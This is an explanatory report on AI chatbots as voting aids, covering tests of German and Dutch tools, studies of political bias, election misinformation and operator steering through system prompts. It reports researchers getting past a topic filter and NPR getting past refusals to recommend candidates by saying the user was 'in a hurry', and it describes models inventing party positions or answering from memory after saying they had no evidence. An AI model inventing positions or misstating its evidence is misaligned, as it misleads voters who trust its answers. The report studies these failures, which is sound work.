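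WAHLWEISE's answers about the SPD's position on Ukraine suggest a reason. The party had agreed with the statement that Germany should continue to support Ukraine militarily, and Dormuth and colleagues note that its programme explicitly commits to this. WAHLWEISE reported no clear position in response to the first wording. In response to the second, it said that the SPD did not agree, on the grounds that the programme did not mention the matter directly. The search had apparently missed the relevant passage, and the model then treated its absence as opposition. A voter who saw only the second answer would have thought that the chancellor's party wanted to stop arming Ukraine.

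The CDU had marked "neutral" on whether the law should restrict strikes in critical infrastructure. WAHLWEISE gave two other answers, both citing party proposals that have nothing to do with strikes. It first reported agreement, on the grounds that the party wanted modern working-time models and digital labour law and so might be open to restrictions. With the second wording it reported disagreement, on the grounds that there was no sign of such a plan and the party instead wanted flexible hours and tax-free overtime pay.

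WAHLWEISE came closer to the parties' replies with the second wording, despite its many unfounded "no" answers, probably because parties rarely mark "neutral". Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations*, collected 4,788 Wahl-O-Mat replies from 64 parties over the German federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025. Of these, 47.5 percent were "agree", 39.7 percent "disagree" and 12.8 percent "neutral". The Dortmund team counted "the programme does not address this" as neutral, so that answer has only about a 13 percent chance of matching. A baseless "no" has roughly a 40 percent chance, so this way of counting rewards guessing.

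WAHLWEISE matched the parties in 46 percent of cases overall, while a tool that answered "agree" to everything would have matched 47.5 percent of the replies that Dalerci and colleagues collected. That share will be somewhat different for five parties in one election, but WAHLWEISE was close to useless as a guide to the parties' Wahl-O-Mat replies.

The Dortmund team also managed to get past WAHLWEISE's topic filter, after which the tool produced false links between the FDP and extremist groups.

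### How many of the differences were errors

Wahl.chat gave different answers two days apart when asked where the Greens stood on the statement that Germany should push for the abolition of the higher EU tariffs on Chinese electric cars. It first answered that the party supported the European Commission in its negotiations with China and wanted countervailing duties, for example on steel, so the party would probably oppose abolishing the tariffs. The second answer described much the same policy but concluded that the material contained no explicit position, so neither agreement nor disagreement could be derived from it.

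The Greens had marked "agree", so in TU Dortmund's *TU Team Investigates Error Susceptibility of AI Voting Aids* (2025), the statistician Marlies Hafer calls both answers incorrect. But the Greens' stated reason, which TU Dortmund published next to the chatbot's answers, makes this much less clear. The party complains of unfair competition from Chinese subsidies, backs the Commission in its negotiations, "including on electric cars", and describes tariffs as only a last resort. That is close to what wahl.chat reported. Someone who read the reason without the "agree" might well conclude that the party was undecided on these particular tariffs.

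The second answer seems good, even though it counts as a difference. It described what the party planned and made clear that this did not settle the question. To match the party's position, wahl.chat would have had to infer "agree", which is hard to find even in the party's own explanation.

Cases like this can arise because the test compared answers with Wahl-O-Mat, while the tools answered mainly from party programmes. The university blurs this difference when it reports that the answers sometimes deviate significantly "from the party programs". The published results include individual examples of this, such as the SPD and Ukraine, but don't show how often it happened. If a programme doesn't address an issue, a grounded chatbot that declines to name a position is doing what its developers promised.

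Neither tool's developers appear to have published a reply to the test. But Martin Schiele of WAHLWEISE had raised the main objection in 2024, when he told heise online that the programmes did not always address Wahl-O-Mat's questions, so his team based its own questions on the programmes' themes. This is a fair defence of an answer such as "no clear position", but not of the answers on the SPD and Ukraine or the 99 changes to disagreement, since a missing passage is no better evidence for "no" than for "yes".

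The method of counting also makes a large difference to wahl.chat's result. Its answers break down into about 285 matches, 74 cases in which only one side was neutral, and 21 opposites. These numbers produce three quite different scores:

- If only an exact match counts, wahl.chat scores 285 ÷ 380, or 75 percent.
- Under Wahl-O-Mat's own points system, which gives half credit when only one side is neutral, it scores (285 × 2 + 74) ÷ 760, or 85 percent.
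- If every answer with a neutral position on either side drops out, at most 285 matches remain against 21 opposites, which makes 93 percent at best.

The third score means that when wahl.chat and the party both took a side, the chatbot gave the opposite of the party's position in at least one of every 15 answers. A voter who asks about ten subjects for two parties could expect one such mistake, and would have no easy way to tell which answer was wrong.

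The figures also describe wahl.chat only as it was during a few days in February 2025. When the researchers repeated some questions between 18 and 21 February, they could not reproduce all of their results, particularly for wahl.chat. They could not tell whether the cause was chance in the model's choice of words, an update to the tool, or its memory of the earlier conversation, which they had no way to clear. With WAHLWEISE, they had started a fresh chat for every question. WAHLWEISE also seemed to run on a fixed model and did not change continuously, which made it more stable but not more accurate.

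### How much the right passage helps

An earlier study, *Investigating LLMs as Voting Assistants via Contextual Augmentation* (Chalkidis, 2024), measured how well models predict parties' positions when the search works perfectly. Before the European election of June 2024, Chalkidis asked two models from the French company Mistral AI, the small Mistral 7B and the larger Mixtral 8×7B, to predict how 27 parties had answered the 30 statements in euandi, the Europe-wide VAA. The parties were the five most popular in each of Germany, France, Italy and Spain, plus seven European party federations. All the questions were in English.

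Chalkidis asked the models to answer from training alone, then tried three ways of adding context. In the first, a web search supplied relevant pages. In the second, the model wrote its own summary of the party and its probable view on the subject before answering. In the third, the model received the excerpt from a programme or public statement that euandi's experts had selected to justify the party's position.

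| Context | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8×7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 82% |
| Web search | about 84% | about 85% |
| The model's own summary | 77% | 84% |
| Excerpt chosen by experts | 91% | 91% |

Web search raised the small model's score by 8 points and the large model's by only about 3, probably because the large model already contained more of the information. Both reached the same score when given the experts' excerpt, so most of the room for improvement was in finding the right passage.

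Finding the relevant passages is hard even in a small collection. For the seven European federations, Chalkidis also tested Mixtral with a search limited to their manifestos. This improved accuracy by only 1.5 points over web search, and when Chalkidis read the paragraphs that the software had found, some were not very relevant. The 91 percent is also a generous upper limit for a real chatbot. Experts had picked each excerpt because it justified the position that the model then had to name, and a search of a 70-page programme would not reliably find such an excerpt for every question.

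Mixtral's accuracy ranged from 50 to 95 percent across political groups in the European Parliament. Chalkidis sorted all answers into agreement or disagreement, so 50 percent is no better than chance. The model did well on groups with a distinct profile, such as the Greens and the right-wing Identity and Democracy group, and worse on the centre-right EPP, the liberal Renew group and the Eurosceptic ECR. The experts' excerpts raised accuracy by 15 points for parties in the ECR and 5 for those in the EPP, which suggests that the model had partly lacked information about them. Good grounding can therefore make a chatbot fairer between parties as well as more accurate.

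These percentages are not comparable with the 75 percent for wahl.chat, because a tool with only two options will match more often by chance. Dalerci and colleagues at the Bundesdruckerei, a German state-owned technology company, provide a closer comparison because they kept "neutral" as a third option. They gave 39 models a statement, a party and an election year, but no documents. The best two, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini, gave the right position in 67.1 percent of cases. GPT-4o, which wahl.chat used at launch, was right in 62.4 percent.

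Wahl.chat's 75 percent was about 13 points higher, but grounding doesn't account for all of that difference. The 64 parties in the larger test include very small ones on which a model will have seen little text, and three of the four elections were years in the past. WAHLWEISE ran on Llama 3. More surprisingly, a later version of that model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 66.3 percent with no documents, 20 points more than WAHLWEISE scored with the programmes. Without documents, a model has to guess from memory, and those guesses were often right. WAHLWEISE's developers had tried to prevent such guessing by hiding party names from the model and telling it to report only what the programmes contained, so when the search missed a passage, the model had nothing else to base an answer on.

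### What newer models do with poor evidence

No later study appears to have repeated the Dortmund comparison on either tool, but *Polistemics* (2026) addresses the question it left open of how a model should answer when the passages don't settle the matter. The benchmark gives a model prepared evidence about a party's position, with no search step, and varies the quality of that evidence. It covers the German and Dutch elections of 2025 and tests three recent models, from the GPT, Claude and Qwen families.

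When given clear evidence, the models scored between 94 and 99 percent for individual German parties on a checklist covering faithfulness, impartiality and openness about uncertainty. Irrelevant extra text made almost no difference, although the researchers warn that real search results can be messier than theirs.

The models differed most when the evidence was missing. The GPT model always abstained. The Claude and Qwen models almost always told the user that there was no evidence, but then often answered from memory. Of these answers, 93 percent from Claude and 79 percent from Qwen matched the party's actual position. The Dortmund test would have counted these matching answers as successes, while *Polistemics* treats them as failures because the model went beyond what it was given. The stricter view seems right for a tool presented as answering from programmes. The match rates were probably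 high partly because the training data of both models ended close to the elections.

Vague evidence led to mistakes like the one on the FDP and heating. The models often attributed a position to a text that did not contain one. Only 61 percent of answers passed the check for making the state of the evidence clear to the user, and about a quarter failed the check for invented information. Using a better model does not eliminate this problem. If anything, the models were better at indicating that they had no evidence than at indicating that their evidence was unclear.

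When two passages contradicted each other, the GPT and Qwen models often gave the first as the party's position in the German test and left out the second. Claude usually mentioned both but did not fully explain either. The bias toward the first passage did not recur in the Dutch test, so it may depend on the parties or the texts. For newer parties such as the BSW, the models tended to merge the two passages into a single position the party did not hold.

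Missing evidence also affected parties unequally. Without any evidence, Qwen's score for the Left was 28 points below its score for the other German parties, because it was especially likely to answer questions about the Left from memory. A chatbot that is even-handed when its search works can thus become uneven when the search fails. These results are somewhat uncertain because other language models did the scoring, without a human check, and each of the three models answered every question only once.

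### Scoring opposite, neutral and abstaining answers

A single agreement rate combines answers that have very different consequences for a voter. Wahl-O-Mat lets a party be neutral but has no category for a position that nobody can find in its programme. Gudiño-Rosero's procedure has a category for unknown positions but none for neutral ones. A sound test of a grounded chatbot needs both, because a programme can leave a question unsettled even when the party is not neutral on it. Blocked questions need a third category, because the chatbot gives no answer to classify as either.

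The table shows invented results for two chatbots. Each answered 100 questions that the party had answered "agree" or "disagree" in a questionnaire.

| Answer | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Same position as the party | 61 | 82 |
| Opposite position | 3 | 18 |
| "The party is neutral" | 3 | 0 |
| "The programme does not settle this" (correct) | 18 | 0 |
| "The programme does not settle this" (a passage does settle it) | 12 | 0 |
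| Blocked or refused | 3 | 0 |

Chatbot B matches the parties' stated positions in 82 percent of cases and chatbot A in 61 percent, but B never answers that it doesn't know, and it gives the opposite position six times as often as A. When A names a side, it is right in 61 of 64 cases, or 95 percent. Someone who asks ten questions would on average get almost two reversed positions from B, and would probably get none from A. A is the better tool for a voter who is willing to open the programme when the chatbot can't answer. B may suit someone who wants a quick impression, though that person is also the least likely to check its answers.

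Developers can also use the separate rows to decide what to repair. The 12 missed passages are a problem with the search. The three blocked questions require a better filter, and opposite positions often require stricter instructions about what the model may infer. The 18 correct abstentions need no repair, but a developer trying to raise the agreement rate would be tempted to turn them into guesses.

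The fourth and fifth rows take the most work to fill in. Before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, two people have to read the programme and mark, for every statement, whether it settles the question. Cases where the programme and the questionnaire seem to conflict, as they may for the Greens and the car tariffs, should be grouped separately, since no answer could agree with both. Questions on which the party marked "neutral" also need a separate table. For these, "the party is neutral" is correct, and an answer that names either side is made up, as both of WAHLWEISE's answers on the CDU and strikes were.

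Testers should ask each question several times, on different days and in different wordings, and report how often the answer switches between for and against. They should also publish the counts for each party, because an overall abstention rate of 20 percent could mean 10 percent for the SPD and 60 percent for a party with only a three-page flyer.

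## What general chatbots say about parties, voting and whom to vote for

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which work without a fixed collection of party programmes, have far more users than wahl.chat or Electify. Some of those users want to know whom to vote for.

### Matching voters with parties

Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash recommend a party for each of 6,022 Germans who had voted in the February 2025 federal election and then taken part in a large academic survey. The model received only each person's positions on three issues, on scales from 1 to 11, and how important each issue was to them, from 1 to 5. The position scales ran from more social services and higher taxes (1) to fewer services and lower taxes (11), from making immigration easier (1) to restricting it (11), and from prioritizing the fight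 against climate change (1) to prioritizing economic growth (11). The prompt left out how each person had voted and their age, education and class. It also left out the parties' positions, so the model had to supply those itself.

To judge the recommendations, Atkinson and Saproza calculated congruence, which measures how closely a voter's preferences match a party's positions:

congruence = −Σ *w* · |*x* − *z*|

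For each issue, *x* is the voter's position, *z* is the party's position and *w* is how important the issue is to the voter. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the gap between the two positions counts, and Σ means the results are added up across all issues. A perfect match scores 0, and the score falls as the gaps grow. The party positions came from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey.

A hypothetical voter's positions are 8 on taxes, 9 on immigration and 6 on climate, and the voter weights these issues 3, 5 and 2. Party A's positions on the same issues are 6, 10 and 8, and party B's are 4, 7 and 5.

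| Issue | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes (weight 3) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Immigration (weight 5) | 5 × 1 = 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| Climate (weight 2) | 2 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Congruence | −15 | −24 |

Party A is the better match. If the same voter cared mainly about climate and gave weights of 1, 1 and 5, party A would score −(2 + 1 + 10) = −13 and party B −(4 + 2 + 5) = −11. Party B would then be the better match, although nobody had changed position. The weights have a wider range than in Wahl-O-Mat, where users can only double an issue's weight. But an issue that a voter calls "not important at all" still has a weight of 1, whereas Wahl-O-Mat users can skip an issue.

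For just over half of the voters, Gemini recommended a party with higher congruence than the one they had voted for. For just over a third, it recommended the party they had voted for, and for just over 12 percent, a worse match. The average gain was 7.84 points, roughly what a voter would gain from a party 1.5 points closer on an issue of maximum importance.

This comparison favors the model because it treats every reason for a vote other than the three issues as a mistake. People who had voted for the BSW or Die Linke (the Left Party) had the largest gains. Other things being equal, their predicted gains were about 10 and 9.5 points higher than those of CDU/CSU voters. The BSW campaigned heavily against sending weapons to Ukraine, an issue that none of the three scales covers. A voter who chose the BSW for that reason would not have been better off with the party that Gemini recommended.

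The same doubt applies to what Atkinson and Saproza consider their most impressive result. The predicted gain was 43 percent higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32 percent higher for people with the least formal education than for those with the most. VAAs tend not to reach these voters, so a tool already on their phones could help them. But the recommendations were no closer to the best available match for these voters than for others. The difference comes from how people had voted, and those who follow politics less may have had other reasons for their choice.

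A harder test compares Gemini's choice with the party that has the highest congruence of all seven, which Atkinson and Saproza call the expert model. The two agreed for just under 70 percent of voters. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29 percent of the sample, while the expert model recommended it to 19 or 20 percent (the paper gives both figures). Gemini recommended Die Linke to under 2 percent, against 5 percent in the expert model. Reluctance to admit voting for the AfD can't explain the gap between the two sets of recommendations, because both are based on the same answers. Some people may have been reluctant, since only 15 percent of the sample reported voting for the AfD, which won 20.8 percent in the election.

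Most of the differences were between parties on the same side of the left-right divide. The extra AfD recommendations went mainly to people whom the expert model matched with the CDU/CSU or the FDP, and most of those whom it matched with Die Linke got the SPD instead. The main exception was a sizeable group whom the expert model matched with the SPD but who got the CDU/CSU.

Atkinson and Saproza offer several possible explanations but test none. The AfD gets a great deal of media coverage, so it probably appears more often in the training text than Die Linke or the BSW. The model may also place the CDU/CSU closer to the middle on immigration than the experts do. Or it may be following the directional theory of voting, in which people prefer the party that takes the strongest position on their side of an issue, rather than measuring distance. Suppose a voter stands at 8 on immigration, one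 party at 7 and another at 11. The first party is closer, at 1 point away instead of 3. The directional theory multiplies the voter's distance from the midpoint of 6 by the party's, so the first party scores 2 × 1 = 2 and the second wins with 2 × 5 = 10.

That would explain why people with moderately strict views on immigration got the AfD instead of the CDU/CSU. It doesn't explain the results on the left, where the same logic should have moved people from the SPD to Die Linke. A bias towards parties with more coverage would fit both patterns. Researchers could narrow down the cause by asking the model to place the seven parties on the three scales, which would separate mistakes about the parties from mistakes in the matching.

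When Atkinson and Saproza repeated the whole test, 85 percent of voters got the same party. The totals for each party barely changed, so the surplus of AfD recommendations wasn't due to chance. For an individual voter, though, a 15 percent risk of getting a different answer to identical input is high, whereas Wahl-O-Mat's arithmetic always produces the same result.

The procedure was also unlike a real conversation. Few people give their views as numbers. Gemini received the voters in files of 20 and had to return the completed table without comment, so it gave no reasons for a voter to question, and one row could have influenced the next. Atkinson and Saproza tested only one model and conclude that it can broadly replicate a VAA such as Wahl-O-Mat. Three issues and expert placements do not fully support that conclusion, given how much Gatti's expert-based and VAA-based figures differed.

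### The Dutch regulator's test

The Dutch data protection authority found a similar pattern before the parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, when it compared four chatbots with the VAAs StemWijzer and Kieskompas. The chatbots came from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and xAI, according to the Indian news site Firstpost. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the authority used 1,500 fictitious voter profiles and asked for the three best-matching parties.

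In over 56 percent of cases, the first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot the figure was over 80 percent. Both figures come from the authority's press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025). DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30 percent for the PVV and 25 percent for GroenLinks-PvdA. The two reports name ten parties. If the profiles had been spread evenly over just those ten, any two should together have come first in about 20 percent of cases.

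The chatbots almost never gave first place to the farmers' party BBB, the Christian democratic CDA, the conservative Protestant SGP or DENK, which has many supporters from migrant backgrounds. This was true even when a profile exactly matched the views of one of these parties. That result is more damaging than anything in the German study, because a profile that copies a party's positions has an obvious best match however one weighs the issues.

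As in Germany, the chatbots seem to have recognised whether a voter leaned left or right and then named a prominent party on that side. This affects voters of small and centrist parties most. Local parties may have the same problem. Beeble's *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, a company blog post, describes a later study in which the Dutch authority found that chatbots often ignored local parties in municipal elections.

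Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called on providers to stop people from using their chatbots for voting advice. It also argued that AI systems that give such advice should meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and consistency. The Act lists systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, so the argument depends on the word "intended", which the Act ties to the provider's stated purpose. OpenAI or Google can reply that they offer a general assistant and discourage voting advice. The authority can answer that a system that names a party on request influences votes, regardless of its terms of use.

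When the Act was adopted in 2024, most of its high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, a month after the Dutch warning, the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses like this one until December 2027 at the latest.

### A model's own answers and its advice

Many studies of political bias have the model itself fill in a VAA. Kurtulus and Kruspe, in *Political Bias in Large Language Models*, put the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2025 German election to three models, 100 times each in German and in English. The models were GPT-3.5 (an early ChatGPT model, already old by then), the Chinese model DeepSeek, and Grok 3 mini from Elon Musk's xAI. The table shows how often two of the models gave the same answer as each party.

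| Party | GPT-3.5, English | GPT-3.5, German | DeepSeek, English | DeepSeek, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 58% | 84% | 39% | 63% |
| SPD | 55% | 76% | 42% | 71% |
| Die Linke | 58% | 66% | 37% | 61% |
| CDU/CSU | 26% | 45% | 24% | 50% |
| FDP | 34% | 45% | 26% | 29% |
| AfD | 11% | 26% | 11% | 26% |

Grok was no exception, even though xAI's leadership had said it wanted a less "woke" model. In English it agreed with the Greens on 66 percent of the statements, the CDU/CSU on 37 percent and the AfD on 11 percent.

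Kurtulus and Kruspe describe the leaning as largely independent of language, and the order of the parties does stay similar. But the models agreed more with every party when the questions were in German, probably because they gave fewer "neutral" answers, which rarely match a party's reply. The percentages of agreement therefore depend partly on how often a model answers "neutral".

The effect of language also varies between models. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) gave the same 38 statements to seven models that anyone can download. One of them, Simplescaling S1, answered "neutral" 21 times in German and never in English. Exler and colleagues turned each model's agreement with the five parties in the Bundestag into an imaginary parliament and calculated its average position, from 100 percent left to 100 percent right. All the models came out left of centre, by an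 average of 9 percent for those with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 14 percent for those with 32 billion, and 22 percent for the larger ones. The scale follows the seating order of the Bundestag, which puts the Greens exactly in the middle, so agreement with the Greens counts as centrist. The link with size is tentative because the paper tested only seven models.

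Gemini recommended the AfD to Germans about one and a half times as often as the expert model did. If models passed on their own views as advice, Gemini would be expected to recommend the AfD too rarely and the Greens too often. The Dutch chatbots favoured one party on the left and one on the far right.

When a model has to respond to a statement such as "Germany should continue to support Ukraine militarily", the prompt describes no voter, so the reply depends on which answer its training made most likely. When it has to advise a voter who wants far less immigration, the prompt gives the voter's position, and the model has to weigh the issues and choose a party using what it learned about the parties' positions. A model can therefore respond to statements much as a Green voter would and still connect strict views on immigration with the AfD, because that link is common in its training text.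 Its own leaning could still affect which party it chooses when a voter's answers fit two equally well, or how warmly it describes them.

The pattern is different again when models predict votes. Atkinson and Saproza cite an earlier study in which von der Heyde and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to guess how people had voted in Germany's 2017 election from details such as their social background and the party they identified with. The model overestimated support for the Greens and for Die Linke, which Gemini hardly ever recommended. None of these studies gave the same model all three tasks, so some of the contrast may come from differences between models, but a fair audit of voting advice would still have to test the advice itself.

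### Refusals that give way

Chatbot companies generally don't want their products to recommend parties or candidates. Before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI wrote that it had instructed ChatGPT not to do so even when a user explicitly asked. But the models Atkinson and Saproza tested usually named a party when pressed. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that most of their guardrails were easy to get around. The exceptions were Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.

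NPR, the US public broadcaster, tested chatbots just before the midterm elections of November 2026 for McQue's story. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the test. NPR invented three New York voters: a liberal who cared most about abortion rights, a conservative who opposed gun regulations, and an independent worried about the cost of living. It then asked Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini about five state races.

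All five chatbots declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by adding that the user was "in a hurry". Within two or three prompts, every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to both the liberal and the conservative. Grok first said it couldn't and wouldn't tell the user whom to vote for, then offered "a simple, quick list". Researchers who ran another election test call such answers "leaky refusals".

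None of the chatbots gave the independent a list. Both US parties promise to lower the cost of living, so that concern doesn't point to either one. Abortion and guns divide the parties so clearly that knowing which issue a voter cares about is almost enough to identify the party, so the two voters who got advice were the ones who needed it least. Gemini refused all three, although Gemini 3 Flash had assigned parties to thousands of Germans when asked to complete a table. Whether a chatbot refuses can depend on the form of the request as well as its content.

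OpenAI replied that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, described the two lists as responses to the criteria in the prompts. It had also recently changed Claude's default instructions to improve its replies to such requests. In a sample from one week of September 2026, about one in 10,000 US conversations with Claude included a question about whom or what to vote for, though the total number of conversations may be very large.

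Users also ask for advice that no congruence score covers, such as how to vote strategically. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who worried that Spencer Pratt, a Republican, might reach the second round of the mayoral election. She asked Claude about strategic voting, and it advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman both advanced. This doesn't prove the advice wrong, since nobody knew the result in advance. Tactical advice depends on the latest polls as well as the voter's preferences, and VAAs avoid this problem by not giving tactical advice.

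### What a web search puts in front of the model

A model without web access will describe candidates as they appeared before its training ended. Developers also keep updating their chatbots, so the answers can change during a campaign. A study of the 2024 US election tracked which adjectives models linked to the candidates (Fortune, 2025). After Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden, Biden's scores fell for nearly every adjective except "incompetent". Harris's scores rose for some of the adjectives he lost ground on, such as "charismatic" and "strategic", while Donald Trump's rose for "competent" and "trustworthy". The researchers do not claim that the change of candidate caused these shifts.

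Live search is a form of grounding that keeps answers up to date, but nobody has selected the sites it draws on, and some of them exist to influence voters. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, picked 12 partisan websites that pose as independent local newspapers, six on each side. It asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that these sites had covered, and 48.2 percent of the 168 answers cited at least one of the sites. NewsGuard's analysts described the test in Politico in September 2026, and Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026) quotes their figures.

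The rate was highest for ChatGPT, at 70.8 percent, and lowest for Grok, at 29.2 percent. If each chatbot answered 24 questions, that is 17 answers for ChatGPT and 7 for Grok. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of all answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. The analysts think this gap may have more to do with how often left-leaning sites publish than with bias in the chatbots. Only one of the 168 answers mentioned that such a source was partisan.

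The questions came from the sites' own coverage, so 48 percent is not the rate for political questions in general. Innovating for the Public Good (2026) gives a better idea of the normal mix in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The analysis covers a much larger collection of 151,872 answers from seven AI services about 63 close races in the 2026 midterms. Local and regional news outlets supplied 17 percent of the citations, national outlets 10.8 percent, social media 6 percent and the candidates' own websites only 4.6 percent. American voters who ask what a candidate plans are therefore unlikely to get an answer based mainly on the candidate's own publications, unlike wahl.chat users.

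The mix of cited sources changed when a question repeated an attack on a candidate. Reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of citations, local news rose to 31 percent, and partisan outlets made up 8.3 percent. All the attacks in this part of the test targeted Democrats, so the results might differ for Republicans. The 8.3 percent is not directly comparable with NewsGuard's 48 percent, because it is a share of citations rather than answers. The whole collection averages more than ten citations per answer. If that holds for the attack questions too, each answer cites a partisan outlet about 0.9 times on average. A site that successfully poses as a local newspaper could also be misclassified as one.

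The choice of search engine can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala compared the news articles that ChatGPT-4o found for about 80 US questions through three searches. In ChatGPT's own interface, 55 percent of the articles came from left-leaning outlets and 6 percent from right-leaning ones, with the rest unlabelled. The shares were 72 and 22 percent with a service called NewsAPI, and 35 and 57 percent with Microsoft's Bing. These are large differences in the material the model had to work with, though an outlet's leaning need not carry over into the answer.

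Publishers' decisions about access to their sites also affect chatbots' answers. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions over two weeks in February 2026, based on BBC reports published the same day. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never did, according to Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The researchers attributed this to licensing and to rules on which programs may collect a site's pages. If reputable publishers block a chatbot and partisan sites allow it, its search results will get worse even if the model doesn't change.

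In one of this study's errors, as with wahl.chat and the FDP, the model found related text but not the text that mattered. A BBC report in Hindi put India's share of the world's merchant sailors at 7 percent, but the model found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10.

### How accurate the resulting answers are

Models make fewer serious mistakes when they already have the right text. For *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of US news articles from the AI features of three web browsers. On average, the article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 14.7 percent contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out, often background the model had added. Xia and colleagues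 call this accuracy, but it measures only whether a summary is faithful to its article, not whether the article is true.

The summaries were also less slanted than the originals for about 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones, and summaries of neutral articles nearly always stayed neutral. Summaries toned down 33.3 percent of articles hostile to the Democrats but only 22.6 percent of those hostile to the Republicans. Xia and colleagues suggest that this gap may reflect differences in how the original articles express their views. Microsoft's Edge, the most faithful of the three browsers, was also the most uneven, reducing the slant of 53 percent of right-leaning articles and 34 percent of left-leaning ones. A language model made these ratings, which the researchers checked against human judgements.

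Chatbots do much worse when they have to find the material themselves. In a study published in May 2026, Forum AI, which has experts judge chatbot answers, put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. An answer could fail on its sources alone and still be correct, so this figure doesn't support the claim in the newsletter Anchor Change, whose author is one of Forum AI's experts, that chatbots get fact-checking wrong "nearly every time". Nearly 36 percent of the election answers contained a factual error. The rate can be higher for longer texts, which offer more chances for mistakes. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026)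 reports that in a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, top chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48 percent.

Some of chatbots' errors in recent years come from answering more often. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports on tests in which NewsGuard asked chatbots about false claims in the news, sometimes with questions designed to mislead them. The share of answers that contained false information rose from 18 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025. In 2024, most chatbots had declined many questions about news and politics. Electify's developers found the same trade-off between answering more often and avoiding errors when they varied how strictly their chatbot had to refuse.

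Searching the web doesn't always make chatbots' answers worse. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an August 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, in which chatbots with web search mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign governments and exposed users to fewer false claims than traditional search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than the ordinary results. Well-known propaganda is an easier case, though, because a search can often find fact-checkers' articles about it, while a claim about a state senate candidate may have only one article behind it.

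### When and how to vote

Questions about registration deadlines and polling dates should be the easiest to answer, since each has one correct answer, published by an election office. In an October 2026 sample, Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, found that 13.9 percent of answers to such questions contained something outdated or wrong. In 5.9 percent, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

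The error rate was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT. The other four services, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features, must have averaged about 7 percent if all seven answered the same number of questions. Bot Mutiny reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. This is worse than giving dates that are too early, because a voter who trusts the answer could miss the deadline.

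Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through Claude's interface for developers, where some of its safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared answers from this interface with answers from the website and found them similar. The objection is reasonable in principle, because a company's instructions for its own website don't automatically apply to requests from other software. Settling the dispute would require a separate error rate for the website. Microsoft did not contest the figures for Copilot and said it had improved the chatbot's replies to election questions.

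Another study before the midterms, States United's *AI and Elections*, found that ChatGPT and Google's AI were becoming more accurate but still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common questions from voters. An incomplete answer can do as much harm as a wrong one if, for example, it leaves out that a voter needs to bring identification.

In tests in Arizona, Nevada and Texas, chatbots refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32 percent of voting questions asked in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. Only 15 percent of the links to official sources in the Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish, so a voter would usually have had to check a deadline in English.

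## Steering a chatbot through instructions and chosen sources

A chatbot can mislead voters by accident, but its operator can also slant its answers on purpose. The easiest way is to add a few sentences to the system prompt. This changes the text the model has to continue, but not the model or what it learned about the parties in training.

Suppose a chatbot has written "The party's plan for the railways is", and the model gives "ambitious" and "expensive" a 20 percent probability each of coming next (the numbers here are invented). If the system prompt instructs the model to present this party as a good choice, the probabilities might change to 45 percent for "ambitious" and 3 percent for "expensive". Once "ambitious" is in the answer, it makes a list of benefits more likely to follow than a list of costs.

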